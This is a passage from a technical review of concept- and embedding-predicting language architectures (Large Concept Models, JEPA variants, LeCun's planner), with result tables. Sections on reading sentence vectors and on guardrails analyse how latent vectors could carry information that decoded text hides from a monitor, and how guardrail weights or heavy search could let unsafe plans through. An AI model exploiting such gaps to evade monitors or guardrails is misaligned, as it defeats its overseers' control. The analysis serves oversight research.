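The second alternative, Quant-LCM, builds a sentence vector by adding stored vectors, one from each of 64 codebooks with 8,192 entries each. The first codebook supplies a rough approximation and each later one corrects the remaining error, much like writing 0.83 as 0.8 plus 0.03. In one variant, softmax gives a probability to every entry in a codebook, so the model can pick one option instead of blending them. The other variant predicts the remaining error as a vector and then picks an entry near it.

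The table compares these versions, each with about 1.6 billion parameters. Both distances are measured on web text. The first is between the predicted vector and the true one, and the second is the same distance after the program decodes the prediction into words and encodes it again. Mutual information measures how much the preceding text helps GPT-2 predict the new sentence. The last two columns are for stories the models wrote after fine-tuning. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference text, and coherence runs from 0 to 1.

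| Model | Distance | Distance after re-encoding | Mutual information | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM (regression) | 0.204 | 0.261 | −0.105 | 23.7 | 0.482 |
| One-Tower (diffusion) | 0.279 | 0.273 | 1.110 | 33.4 | 0.968 |
| Two-Tower (diffusion) | 0.265 | 0.261 | 1.134 | 33.6 | 0.938 |
| Quant-LCM, predicting vectors | 0.279 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 30.9 | 0.847 |
| Quant-LCM, predicting entries | 0.270 | 0.282 | 0.359 | 28.0 | 0.704 |
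| Token-level Llama, 1.4 billion parameters | – | – | – | 34.9 | 0.984 |

Base-LCM comes closest to the true vectors but writes the worst text, as expected from the averaging argument. Its advantage in distance disappears once the decoder turns its predictions into sentences. Quantisation helps less than diffusion, perhaps because SONAR's vectors were not designed to be split up this way. Even with all 64 codebooks, the reconstructed sentences reach only about 70% of the usual word-overlap score. The small Llama, trained on the same data as the LCMs, beats all of them, though it beats the diffusion models only narrowly.

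### The 7-billion-parameter model

Barrault and colleagues then scaled the Two-Tower version to 7 billion parameters and trained it on 2.7 trillion tokens, or 142 billion sentences. After fine-tuning it to follow instructions, they compared it with token-level models of similar size on summarisation and on expanding a summary into a longer text. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Task | LCM 7B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
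|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news (CNN DailyMail) | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Summarising news in about one sentence (XSum) | 23.7 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 20.4 |
| Summarising long documents to 5% of their length | 26.9 | 25.2 | 21.4 | 37.7 |
| The same, to 10% | 29.4 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 42.9 |
| The same, to 20% | 31.7 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 46.9 |
| Expanding CNN DailyMail summaries | 30.9 | 35.5 | 34.2 | 37.8 |
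| Expanding XSum summaries | 23.8 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 28.8 |

The LCM leads on short news summaries but scores far below Llama on long documents, where planning in sentences should give it an advantage. Its training data contained few long documents, and Barrault and colleagues suspect that Llama's training data may have included the test data.

The token-level models do better on other measures, even for short summaries. A classifier that estimates whether sentences are grammatical gave the LCM 0.77 on CNN DailyMail, while the three chat models scored at least 0.96. Barrault and colleagues point out that human summaries scored only 0.85 on that dataset and suggest that such classifiers are biased towards text from language models. On XSum, however, human summaries scored 0.99 and the LCM 0.68, so this bias can't explain the whole gap. The LCM's summaries also scored lower than those of humans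 and the other models for capturing the main ideas.

The LCM's results in other languages are more distinctive. It was trained only on English, yet it scored above 20 on news summaries in Burmese, Hausa, Welsh and Southern Pashto, and 30.4 in Vietnamese. Across the six test languages that Llama officially supports, the LCM averaged 20.2 and Llama 19.7. That lead comes almost entirely from English, where the LCM scored 23.5 and Llama 20.7. Without English, both average about 19.5. Matching Llama in languages the LCM wasn't trained on is still a good result, although SONAR had learned all of them from translations.

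The researchers also tested explicit planning. They trained a model to predict where a paragraph should end and then to predict a vector for a short description of what should come next. The coherence of its output, which Llama graded from 0 to 5, rose from 2.74 to 2.82, a statistically significant but small difference.

### Fragile vectors and long sentences

Barrault and colleagues call a sentence vector fragile if adding a little noise to it changes the meaning of the decoded sentence. They added noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text, decoded them and compared the results with the originals. The most fragile 5% were typically links, references, identification codes, numbers and text that mixed languages. Long sentences were more fragile than short ones, and those over 250 characters were especially difficult. Splitting them doesn't always help, because a cut in the wrong place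 can leave even more fragile pieces.

They trace part of this to SONAR, which was trained on fairly short sentences from translation data. Its training placed sentences with nearly the same meaning close together but did little to organise sentences that are only loosely related, and a model that predicts the next sentence needs both. A new decoder they trained on noisy vectors was more robust.

Some difficulties would remain even with a better encoder. Almost every sentence in a large body of text occurs only once, so the model rarely trains on the same target twice, whereas a token-level model trains on common tokens millions of times. The diffusion models also cannot easily assign a probability to a candidate sentence, which rules out the usual methods of searching for the best sequence. A small error in the prediction can produce a vector that does not correspond to any valid sentence.

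### Bringing tokens back

Later models go back to training at least partly on tokens. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) still predicts a SONAR vector for each sentence, but passes it through the frozen decoder and trains the transformer to raise the probability of each token in the true sentence. This avoids the averaging problem without diffusion. If "She opened the letter" and "She burned the letter" are equally likely, a good vector makes the decoder give each verb a probability of one half.

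The SONAR-LLM paper compares models with up to 900 million parameters, all trained on simple children's stories. GPT-4o graded their grammar out of ten, giving the token-level model 9.1, SONAR-LLM 7.1, the diffusion LCM 3.9 and the regression LCM 2.1. The diffusion LCM did much worse here than in Meta's own experiments, possibly because it needs more data. SONAR-LLM would use less computation than a token-level model for texts longer than about 4,096 tokens, but that assumes sentences of 60 tokens, three to six times the length that Barrault and colleagues assume.

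Exact details remained a weakness. When Dragunov and colleagues fine-tuned a larger version to retrieve a number from a long text, it was right 21.6% of the time. Training the decoder as well raised this to 41%. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes Meta's successor to SONAR and an accompanying model, Spectrum, that also trains on tokens. Spectrum reads earlier sentences only as vectors but writes the new sentence token by token.

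The Thought Gestalt model, from Borazjanizadeh and McClelland's *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), has no separate encoder. It writes ordinary tokens and, at the end of each sentence, stores one vector from a middle layer in a memory of up to 40 sentences. While writing the next sentence, it can attend to this memory but not to the tokens of earlier sentences. The model is trained only on next-token prediction, and gradients flow back through the memory, so it learns to store whatever helps it predict later text. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2 needed 5–8% more data or 33–42% more parameters to reach the same loss. Storing a vector after a fixed number of tokens instead of after each sentence reduced the gain, which supports using the sentence as the unit. But the largest of these runs used only 50 million training tokens, so they are weak evidence about models of practical size.

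### Next-concept prediction

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller concepts. Its model, ConceptLM, averages the network's internal vectors over four tokens at a time. It splits each average into segments and learns a codebook of 64 typical values for each segment. With 12 segments, the codebooks could represent 64¹² concepts, or about 5 × 10²¹. A small transformer predicts the next concept, and the model adds this prediction to its token vectors before choosing each token.

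The predicted concept is a weighted average of codebook entries, trained with squared error, so it blends the possible continuations much as Base-LCM does. The blending does less harm here because the concept is only a hint for the token-level part of the model, which still conditions on every earlier token and selects the next one from a softmax distribution.

Liu and colleagues report that ConceptLM outperforms GPT-2 models trained on the same data. At 774 million parameters, ConceptLM averaged 44.0% on nine tests and GPT-2 averaged 42.8%. Adding layers to GPT-2 to match ConceptLM's size did not help. However, ContextLM, an earlier model that works with groups of tokens but has no explicit concept target, reached 43.9%, so most of the gain at this size seems to come from the added level of processing rather than from predicting concepts. When the researchers converted Llama 3.1 8B to this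 design, it scored an average of 0.4 points higher than it did with ordinary further training.

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion training tokens. The model reached the final training loss of OLMo 3 7B, an openly documented token-level model, after training on 51.3% of the same data. By the end of training, it scored 2.45 points higher on average across tests and 5.99 points higher on GSM8K. Part of that advantage comes from having more parameters. Compared with a token-level model of equal size, it came close to the same loss with 85% of the computation. The model also has extra connections between its layers, which can improve performance even without concept prediction. Even so, this is the strongest evidence that predicting something larger than a token can improve a language model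 at large scale, although the model still writes one token at a time.

A group of four tokens can cut across a phrase or join the end of one sentence to the start of the next. According to the report, models such as DLCM, H-Net and the Byte Latent Transformer place boundaries according to the text, so their units vary in length. H-Net and the Byte Latent Transformer do this with raw bytes instead of tokens, and Liu and colleagues note that these models still train on ordinary next-unit prediction.

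Continuous autoregressive models compress a few tokens into one vector, predict the next vector and decode it into the same number of tokens. With four tokens per vector, a 500-token reply takes 125 predictions instead of 500. A few tokens are easier to reconstruct exactly than a whole sentence, but the target is still a continuous vector, so these models need their own way to avoid the averaging problem.

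### Reading a sentence vector

Barrault and colleagues say one advantage of their approach is that it makes long texts easier to read and edit. In *The Future of AI*, a review based largely on blog posts, videos and social media, Ahmad and Goel (2025) go further and describe LCMs as a new standard for interpretability. This claim has some merit, because researchers usually need special tools to interpret a vector inside a network, whereas anyone can run a predicted SONAR vector through the decoder and get a sentence. The decoder is also separate from the LCM, so training the LCM does not change how the decoder translates vectors into words. In the planning experiment, an observer could decode the plan itself.

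The decoded sentence can still differ from what the vector encodes. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), the SONAR decoder produced "I like to walk in the park" from the point halfway between the vectors for "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library". It also produced a restaurant review describing excellent food and slow service from the point halfway between a review describing terrible food and slow service and one describing excellent food and prompt service. The paper treats such results as a sign that SONAR arranges meanings sensibly. They are a problem for an observer, though, because a model whose prediction falls between two sentences could produce a vector that decodes into a third, and the text would not show the uncertainty.

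In the first example, a point a quarter of the way from one sentence to the other still decoded into the original sentence. Different vectors can therefore produce identical text, and the LCM's next prediction depends on the vector, not on the text. A SONAR vector has 1,024 numbers, which even at 8 bits each makes 8,192 bits, while 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 262,000 need only about 360 bits. Nobody has shown that an LCM uses this extra capacity to carry hidden information, and its training does little to encourage this, since every prediction has to match the vector of a real sentence.

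The distances in the first table do not show how much decoding changes a predicted vector. The Two-Tower model's prediction is about as far from the true vector before decoding as after it, but the vectors before and after decoding could still be far from each other. A better test would measure the distance between each predicted vector and its re-encoded version. Fragility is also greatest for links, numbers and identification codes, which a monitor most needs to read accurately to spot a suspicious payment or network connection.

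One remedy would be to decode every sentence, encode the text again and give the model only the new vector. Anything the words did not express would be lost before the next step. An earlier model, SentenceVAE, has to work this way because its input and output vectors belong to different spaces. Encoding the text again takes extra computation, and errors in the decoded text would affect everything that follows. The remedy would also only restore what an autoregressive model's chain of thought already provides, text that both the observer and the model read.

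The successors are harder to inspect in this respect. Thought Gestalt's memory vectors have no decoder, and they carry results from a middle layer back to the lowest layers without first turning them into tokens. This bypasses the limit behind Korbak's argument that long calculations must appear in the written text. In the NCP model, earlier concept predictions feed into later ones, and each is a blend of codebook entries with no fixed translation into words. Both models still write ordinary text that a monitor can read, but they can also pass forward information that the text leaves out.

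## LLM-JEPA and VL-JEPA: predicting representations of text

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) usually learns its encoder and predictor together, whereas the Large Concept Model uses an existing encoder. Yann LeCun proposed JEPAs in 2022 as part of a wider plan for AI, and researchers first applied them to images (I-JEPA) and video (V-JEPA). The survey *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) also lists a version for graphs. Language versions are newer and mostly small.

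### Learning to predict vectors

A JEPA has three parts. One encoder, f, turns the visible context x into a vector, and a second encoder, f̄, turns the target y into another. A predictor, g, then tries to produce the second vector from the first. The error is the distance between the two vectors:

Loss = ‖ g(f(x)) − f̄(y) ‖²

In I-JEPA, x is a picture with some regions hidden, and y is one of the hidden regions. A model that predicted pixels would have to guess the position of every leaf on a hidden tree. A JEPA's encoder can omit those positions from its vector, so the predictor doesn't have to guess them.

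But an encoder that can discard detail canesatisfy the training objective by discarding everything. If both encoders produce the vector (1, 0) for every input, the predictor can reach zero error by always producing (1, 0), and the model learns nothing. Researchers call this collapse. In partial collapse, the vectors still vary, but only along a few dimensions.

A common defence against collapse is to make the target encoder a slowly moving average of the context encoder. After each training step, its parameters become 99.6% of their old values plus 0.4% of the context encoder's. Training adjusts only the context encoder and the predictor, so it can't directly move the target towards the prediction. This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a constant output would still give zero error.

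Contrastive losses such as InfoNCE penalise a constant output because the model has to pick out the right target from a batch that also contains the targets of other examples. If all the vectors in a batch of four are identical, each target gets a probability of 1/4 and the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. An encoder that separates the four can bring the loss close to zero. Other methods add a penalty on the vectors themselves. VICReg penalises dimensions that barely vary between examples, Barlow Twins penalises dimensions that duplicate one another, and SIGReg pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution equally wide in every direction. Developers can also freeze the target encoder, or train the network on a second task that a collapsed encoder would fail.

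### Many ways to say one thing

A JEPA has less to gain from text than from images. Writers have already left out most of the irrelevant detail, and a softmax can give an exact probability to every possible next token, which can't be done for every possible picture. A vector is also enough to classify an image, but people expect a language model to write, so a model that predicts vectors needs a decoder.

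*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) argues that the main obstacle is the number of valid ways to complete a sentence. Squared error is lowest when a model predicts the average of them, which was also a problem for the regression version of the Large Concept Model. A JEPA has a further problem because its encoder is still being trained and can reduce the error by moving the representations closer together. Suppose "The film was ..." is equally likely to end in "superb", which the encoder places at +1, or "dreadful", at −1. The best prediction is 0, with an average squared error of 1. If the encoder moves the two words to +0.1 and −0.1, the error falls to 0.01, but the prediction is no better and the encoder has lost most of the difference between praise and criticism.

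To test this, Dinh and Vo built a text version of I-JEPA, called T-JEPA, and trained it on 100,000 English sentences with short spans hidden. They also trained an image model on 100,000 pictures using the same schedule. They tracked collapse using effective rank, which is 4 if the vectors vary equally along four directions and 1 if they vary along only one. On held-out sentences, T-JEPA's effective rank stayed near 4.7 until training became unstable at step 9,340, and later fell to 1.6. The variance among plausible completions fell to about a tenth of its earlier value, as in the two-word example. T-JEPA showed the same pattern in five runs on different samples of sentences. The image model stayed stable.

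They then trained a T-JEPA on 3 million sentences and tested whether its vectors were useful for other tasks. It identified the sentiment of film reviews 50.0% of the time and scored 33.3% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, both at chance. BERT, which was trained on the same text but predicted the hidden tokens, scored 81.9% and 59.7%. Barlow Twins scored 64.3% and 45.6%. The best evidence that ambiguity causes the poor results comes from BYOL, a similar method that also predicts vectors. It scored 50.2% on the film reviews when the researchers hid words and 61.8% when they replaced words with plausible alternatives, which leaves less to guess.

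Some of the other measurements are less convincing. The healthy image model also had an effective rank below 5, out of 1,280 dimensions, so this measure barely distinguished the two models before the instability. Dinh and Vo found that T-JEPA's targets varied about twice as much as the image model's, but they measured the two differently. For text they compared 16 different completions, while for images they compared altered copies of the actual region, which leaves out other things the region could have contained.

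The paper therefore shows that one simple kind of JEPA, with squared error and a slowly moving target encoder, collapses on masked text at small scale. It does not show that predicting vectors can't work for language, and Dinh and Vo don't claim that it does. Data2vec, a model from 2022, is a partial counterexample to that broader claim. It predicts the vectors of hidden inputs without predicting tokens, and according to Wyatt and colleagues it achieved competitive results in language, vision and speech.

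### LLM-JEPA

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, keep next-token prediction and add a JEPA term to it:

Loss = Σ L(next token) + λ · d( Pred(Enc(Text)), Enc(Code) )

Text and Code are two views of the same content, such as a description of a program and the program itself. The distance d is one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. λ sets the weight of the JEPA term.

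The language model serves as both the encoder and the predictor. A view's embedding is the last layer's vector at its final token. The program predicts the code's embedding by appending k special tokens to the description and taking the vector at the last one. If k is 0, nothing is predicted and the loss term just pulls the two embeddings together. The program processes both views in one input but blocks attention between them so that the code's embedding can't draw on the description.

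LLM-JEPA uses the JEPA term and the special tokens only during training. The trained model keeps the same architecture and still writes one token at a time, so LLM-JEPA is a way of training an autoregressive transformer. Tools that monitor a model's written reasoning can be used on it without changes.

The table compares results from ordinary fine-tuning and LLM-JEPA, averaged over five runs. In NL-RX-SYNTH and NL-RX-TURK, the model writes regular expressions (search patterns for text) that match English descriptions. In Spider it writes database queries, and in NQ-Open it answers factual questions.

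| Model | Task | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | LLM-JEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | NL-RX-SYNTH | 57.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | NL-RX-TURK | 22.5 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 32.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Spider | 47.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | NQ-Open | 20.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | HellaSwag | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | NL-RX-SYNTH | 33.7 | 43.1 |
| OpenELM 1.1B | NL-RX-SYNTH | 12.1 | 25.4 |
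| OLMo 2 1B | NL-RX-SYNTH | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | NL-RX-SYNTH | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | NL-RX-SYNTH | 87.3 | 87.8 |

LLM-JEPA scores higher in every comparison, but its large gains are all on regular expressions and mostly where ordinary fine-tuning did badly. Huang and colleagues tried up to 20 combinations of k and λ for each result and reported the best, which could explain some of the smallest gains.

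Huang and colleagues found that the distance between the two embeddings did not shrink during ordinary next-token fine-tuning. Adding the JEPA term reduced the distance without making next-token prediction worse, but a model trained only on the JEPA term produced empty outputs. They conclude that the term mainly acts as a regulariser, something that steers training towards solutions that generalise better.

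The LLM-JEPA paper suggests that its training method helps by simplifying the relation between the two views. After LLM-JEPA training, a linear function could map description embeddings onto code embeddings with an error of about 4, compared with about 3,000 after ordinary fine-tuning. This doesn't prove that the embeddings are richer, since partly collapsed embeddings would also be easy to map.

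The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because the model has to process the two views separately as well as together. Huang and colleagues reduced the total to about 1.25 times that of ordinary fine-tuning by leaving the JEPA term out of 75% of batches. With a higher λ to compensate, this version reached 73.1% on NL-RX-SYNTH. LLM-JEPA with the term in every batch reached 64.0% with the same total computation.

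The need for paired data is harder to avoid because most text has no second version with the same meaning. Wyatt and colleagues consider this the method's main limitation. Huang and colleagues tried pretraining a model from scratch on groups of five paraphrases, then fine-tuning it normally to classify reviews. Its accuracy rose from 56.6% to 57.8% on a task with two labels and from 26.5% to 27.2% on one with five. All four scores are close to chance, so they are weak evidence about whether the method would help with pretraining at scale.

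### Replay and diffusion versions

*ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) reports that LLM-JEPA kept making mistakes even when the embeddings of a description and its code were almost perfectly aligned. LLM-JEPA also got some answers wrong that it had got right earlier in training. The paper's method stores past examples and, at each step, trains on a few of them again with both the next-token and the JEPA loss.

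On NL-RX-SYNTH, this raised accuracy from 68.8% to 83.7% with equal computation. Only part of this gain came from replaying old examples. In a control experiment, Pu, Fan and Lian applied the extra loss to the current examples instead, and accuracy still reached about 81.2%. Replay added another 2 to 4 points, and choosing the old examples at random worked at least as well as the two more elaborate rules.

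Much of LLM-JEPA's advantage on this task may come from learning when to stop. In their breakdown of errors, about four-fifths of the mistakes after ordinary fine-tuning were expressions that were too long. LLM-JEPA fixed 53% of these but only 21% of the expressions that had the right length and the wrong content. Learning when to stop can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B improved from 35.8% to 63.6% even under a rule that ignored anything written after a correct expression, although its results varied widely between runs.

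*DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) removes the need for pairs by using masked diffusion models. It masks the same text twice, hiding 20% of the tokens in one copy and 70% in the other. The model learns to predict the embedding of the heavily masked copy from that of the lightly masked one, and also learns to restore the hidden tokens as usual. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) also makes its views from a single text, by cutting spans of different lengths from an image caption.

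DLLM-JEPA also adds less computation than LLM-JEPA. A backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. An ordinary training step therefore takes about as much computation as 3 forward passes, and an LLM-JEPA step takes as much as 6. A DLLM-JEPA step takes as much as 4, because the first embedding comes from the pass that restores the tokens and the second needs only a forward pass.

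The largest gain in Nam's main comparison is on GSM8K, where LLaDA scored 42.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 61.3% with DLLM-JEPA. Both scores are below the 70.3% that LLaDA's developers reported before any fine-tuning, although the test settings differed. The aggressive fine-tuning schedule probably damaged the model, and the JEPA term limited the damage. The baseline run also scored low partly by chance. With a gentler schedule and three runs of each method, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 65.2% and DLLM-JEPA averaged 67.1%, and this 1.9-point gain is a better guide to what the method adds.

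Much of the improvement here also came from stopping at the right point. In one run on a Python programming test, exact matches rose by 21.9 points. Of these, 18.5 points came because the model no longer added text after a correct answer, and 3.4 because it wrote better code.

DLLM-JEPA also has a side effect that may matter more to anyone studying a model's activations. On GSM8K, it moved LLaDA's activations 1.4 to 3.6 times as far from their original positions as ordinary fine-tuning did, even though the model lost less of its ability to predict Wikipedia text. The effect was absent on two other tasks. Where it does occur, a tool fitted to the original model's activations might work less well after training, even if the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

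### VL-JEPA

LLM-JEPA and DLLM-JEPA both still learn to predict tokens, so neither shows what JEPA training alone can do with language. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because its main training involves no token prediction. The model takes an image or video and a question, and predicts the embedding of the answer. It has 1.6 billion parameters and combines a frozen V-JEPA 2 video encoder, a predictor built from eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and a text encoder that supplies the target embeddings. The predictor is still a transformer, but it produces the whole embedding in one pass. A separate decoder turns the embedding into words when a user needs them.

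Chen and colleagues argue that one reason to predict embeddings is that an answer can be phrased in many valid ways. A model asked what happens when someone flips a light switch could reply that the lamp goes off or that the room gets dark. These answers share few tokens, but the text encoder can learn to place them close together, so the predictor has a single target. Dinh and Vo worry that this merging discards distinctions. Losing them does little harm when a model only has to recognise an event, but a model that has to choose exact words needs them. If the answers describe different events, such as the lamp going off or the bulb already being broken, a single vector still has to compromise between them.

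The InfoNCE loss protects VL-JEPA from collapse and allows the text encoder to be trained together with the predictor. It also worked better than squared error for classifying and retrieving videos when the text encoder was frozen. But in LLM-JEPA, replacing cosine similarity with InfoNCE cut accuracy from 71.5% to 34.4%, well below ordinary fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues trained VL-JEPA and a token-predicting model with the same vision encoder and data. After 15 million examples, VL-JEPA scored 14.8 on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human ones, while the token model scored 7.1. In video classification, VL-JEPA's top five choices included the right label 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the token model. VL-JEPA had half as many trainable parameters, though that count leaves out SONAR, which supplied the target embeddings in this experiment. These results are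 good evidence that embeddings are easier to learn from early in training. But the full VL-JEPA model was trained on 3.3 billion examples, and the comparison doesn't show whether the token model would catch up after that many.

Before fine-tuning, the full model averaged 52.5% on eight video classification datasets, compared with 44.7% for Perception Encoder, the best of the general-purpose models tested. It did best at recognising actions and trailed on some datasets where the appearance of a scene matters more. After fine-tuning, it scored 61.5% on GQA, a set of questions about images, compared with 66.6% for the best older model in the comparison. In these question-answering tests, VL-JEPA picks the candidate answer whose embedding is closest to its prediction, so the scores don't measure how well it writes.

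VL-JEPA can also process a video as a stream of embeddings, decoding them into text only when they change substantially. On videos averaging six minutes, decoding this way about once every 2.85 seconds matched the quality of decoding once per second. However, the test divided each video into segments after the model had processed the whole video, while a live system would have to decide when to decode without seeing what comes next.

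A person supervising such a system would see text only for the moments it decodes. The system could store the other embeddings for a monitor to decode later, but the monitor would depend on how faithfully the decoder translates them, as with the Large Concept Model's sentence vectors. Chen and colleagues don't present VL-JEPA as a general replacement for models that generate tokens, which they acknowledge excel at reasoning, using tools and acting as agents. They did not test VL-JEPA on these tasks.

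## LeCun's proposal for AI controlled by built-in objectives

VL-JEPA predicts the representation of an answer, but Yann LeCun's larger aim is a system that predicts the consequences of its own actions and uses those predictions to plan. He sketches one in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and says that almost all of its ideas come from earlier work by others. The system would contain a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after a given action, and a cost, which is high for outcomes the system should avoid. It would then search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun considers such a system controllable by construction, because its designers write part of the cost and training can't alter that part. He thinks developers have no comparable way to control a model that predicts tokens.

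### How the system would choose an action

According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the architecture has six modules. The perception module turns sensor data into a vector s[0], which represents the current state of the world. The actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on, and the world model predicts the state after each one:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

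The cost module assigns an energy C to every predicted state, and the plan's total cost is their sum:

F = Σ C(s[t])

The actor adjusts the actions to lower F, for example by gradient descent through the world model, and repeats this until the cost stops falling. The system then carries out only the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

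Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control and have used predictive models this way since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the system learns its world model from data. He proposes a JEPA for the world model because it can leave out unpredictable details.

The cost has two parts:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The designers fix the intrinsic costs ICᵢ. LeCun's examples for a robot include costs for dangerous heat, a low battery and the pain of people nearby. He writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The trainable costs TCⱼ make up the critic, a network that learns from stored experience to predict later intrinsic costs, so that the planner doesn't have to simulate the distant future. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) calls this approach objective-driven AI. He has since described fixed safety terms as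 guardrails.

An immutable term can still lose its influence. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ so that the system can focus on different goals at different times, and a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect. If the configurator learns from experience, training could switch off a guardrail without altering it. Designers would also have to fix a minimum weight for each guardrail.

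The system can also choose actions without using the cost. Planning is slow, so LeCun adds a reactive mode, in which a policy network chooses an action directly from the current state. The network learns by imitating the planner's choices, so guardrails affect it only through the examples it has seen. In an unfamiliar situation, it might choose an action that the planner would have rejected. The system could check each proposed action with the world model before carrying it out, but this would make the reactive mode slower.

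### The case against next-token prediction

LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive models, which he has made in talks since 2023, is that their errors compound. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course. If this probability is the same for every token, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01, this is 90% for 10 tokens, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000. Better training could lower e, but reliability would still fall exponentially with length.

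The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions fit language poorly. The risk of error varies from token to token. Many tokens follow almost automatically from the text so far, and serious mistakes tend to occur at a few decisions. If an answer of 100 tokens contains 5 decisions with a 1% risk each and the other tokens are practically certain, the whole answer is correct about 95% of the time.

Models can also recover from many mistakes, as when Gemma 4 gave the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and corrected it after writing out the working. If a model goes off course with probability 0.01 at each token and, once off course, recovers with probability 0.1 at each token, the probability that a long answer ends on course settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91%, and no longer depends on length.

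Google's tests of Gemma 4 show that e = 0.01 is far too high for current models. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its answers averaged roughly 7,000 tokens on seven benchmarks, and it got more than three-quarters of the questions right on most tests. For a 7,000-token answer to be right three times in four, e must be about 0.00004 under the formula, or one fatal token in 24,000. Either fatal errors are extremely rare or the model recovers from most of its mistakes. One invalid step is enough to spoil a mathematical proof, yet LeCun acknowledged in Seoul in October 2026 that AI can now prove theorems, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

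The argument is stronger when a mistake can't be undone, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. But LeCun's planner also faces compounding errors, because its world model feeds each prediction into the next. If every step enlarges an error by 10%, the error is 17 times as large after 30 steps. The planner can limit this by replanning after each real action, but an autoregressive agent can also read the result of one action before choosing the next.

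In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun also objects that a pure language model does no search, because it writes an answer without comparing it with alternatives (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He accepts that some systems generate many answers and use a second network to choose among them, but considers this a primitive kind of search. Blondel and colleagues proved, however, that next-token prediction can in principle take account of what comes later in the text, even without search.

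LeCun's other objection, which matters more for control, is that developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, but there are infinitely many possible questions, and the model can fail badly on those its training did not cover. A planner could apply the same cost function to a situation nobody had anticipated. But it would still need to predict what happens in that situation, and its world model also learned from a limited set of examples, so a gap in its training data would lead to wrong predictions.

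### How a guardrail changes a plan

Suppose a robot in a café has to carry a pot of hot coffee to a table. Its task cost is the number of minutes it takes. A guardrail adds a penalty if it comes within a metre of anyone:

penalty = w · max(0, 1 − d)

where d is its smallest distance from a person in metres and w is the guardrail's weight. The planner compares three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Smallest distance | Cost at w = 0 | Cost at w = 2 | Cost at w = 20 |
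|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the crowd | 2 | 0.2 m | 2 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Along the counter | 3 | 0.8 m | 3 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Around the outside | 5 | 3 m | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without the guardrail, the robot goes through the crowd. At w = 2, it goes along the counter and still breaks the one-metre rule, because the two minutes saved outweigh the penalty of 0.4. It stays at least a metre from everyone only if w is above 10. Designers could instead reject every plan that breaks the rule, but they would then have to decide what the robot should do when no plan complies.

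The example also shows an advantage of LeCun's approach. Changing w changes the robot's behaviour immediately, without retraining. A language model's developers can reward it for caution during training, but afterwards they can't find a single number in the network that sets how cautious it is.

The guardrail keeps people safe only if the cost captures what the designers meant. They wanted the robot not to scald anyone, and distance from people is only a stand-in for that. The robot could keep its distance from everyone and still leave the pot at the edge of a table, where a child might later pull it down.

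The world model must also be accurate. Suppose the people in the crowd step aside nine times out of ten. A model that predicts only the most likely outcome will predict a clear path, so the penalty for this route will be zero however large w is. LeCun treats representing several possible outcomes as an essential problem, but solving it would not be enough here. At w = 20, the average cost of going through the crowd is 2 + 0.1 × 16 = 3.6, which is again the lowest of any route. The designers also have to decide whether the planner should score a route by its average outcome or its worst one.

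Being accurate on average is not enough either, because the planner searches for plans with low predicted costs, and some of those predictions are wrong. Suppose the learned parts of the system wrongly rate one unsafe plan in a thousand as safe. If the planner considers 1,000 unsafe plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is rated safe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 10,000 plans it is almost certain. If the misjudged plan is also quicker than every safe one, the planner will choose it. Following the slope of the cost can make this worse, because it leads the planner towards errors it would otherwise find only by chance. More search can therefore make a guardrail less reliable, even though it helps the system with its task.

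### Byrnes's objection

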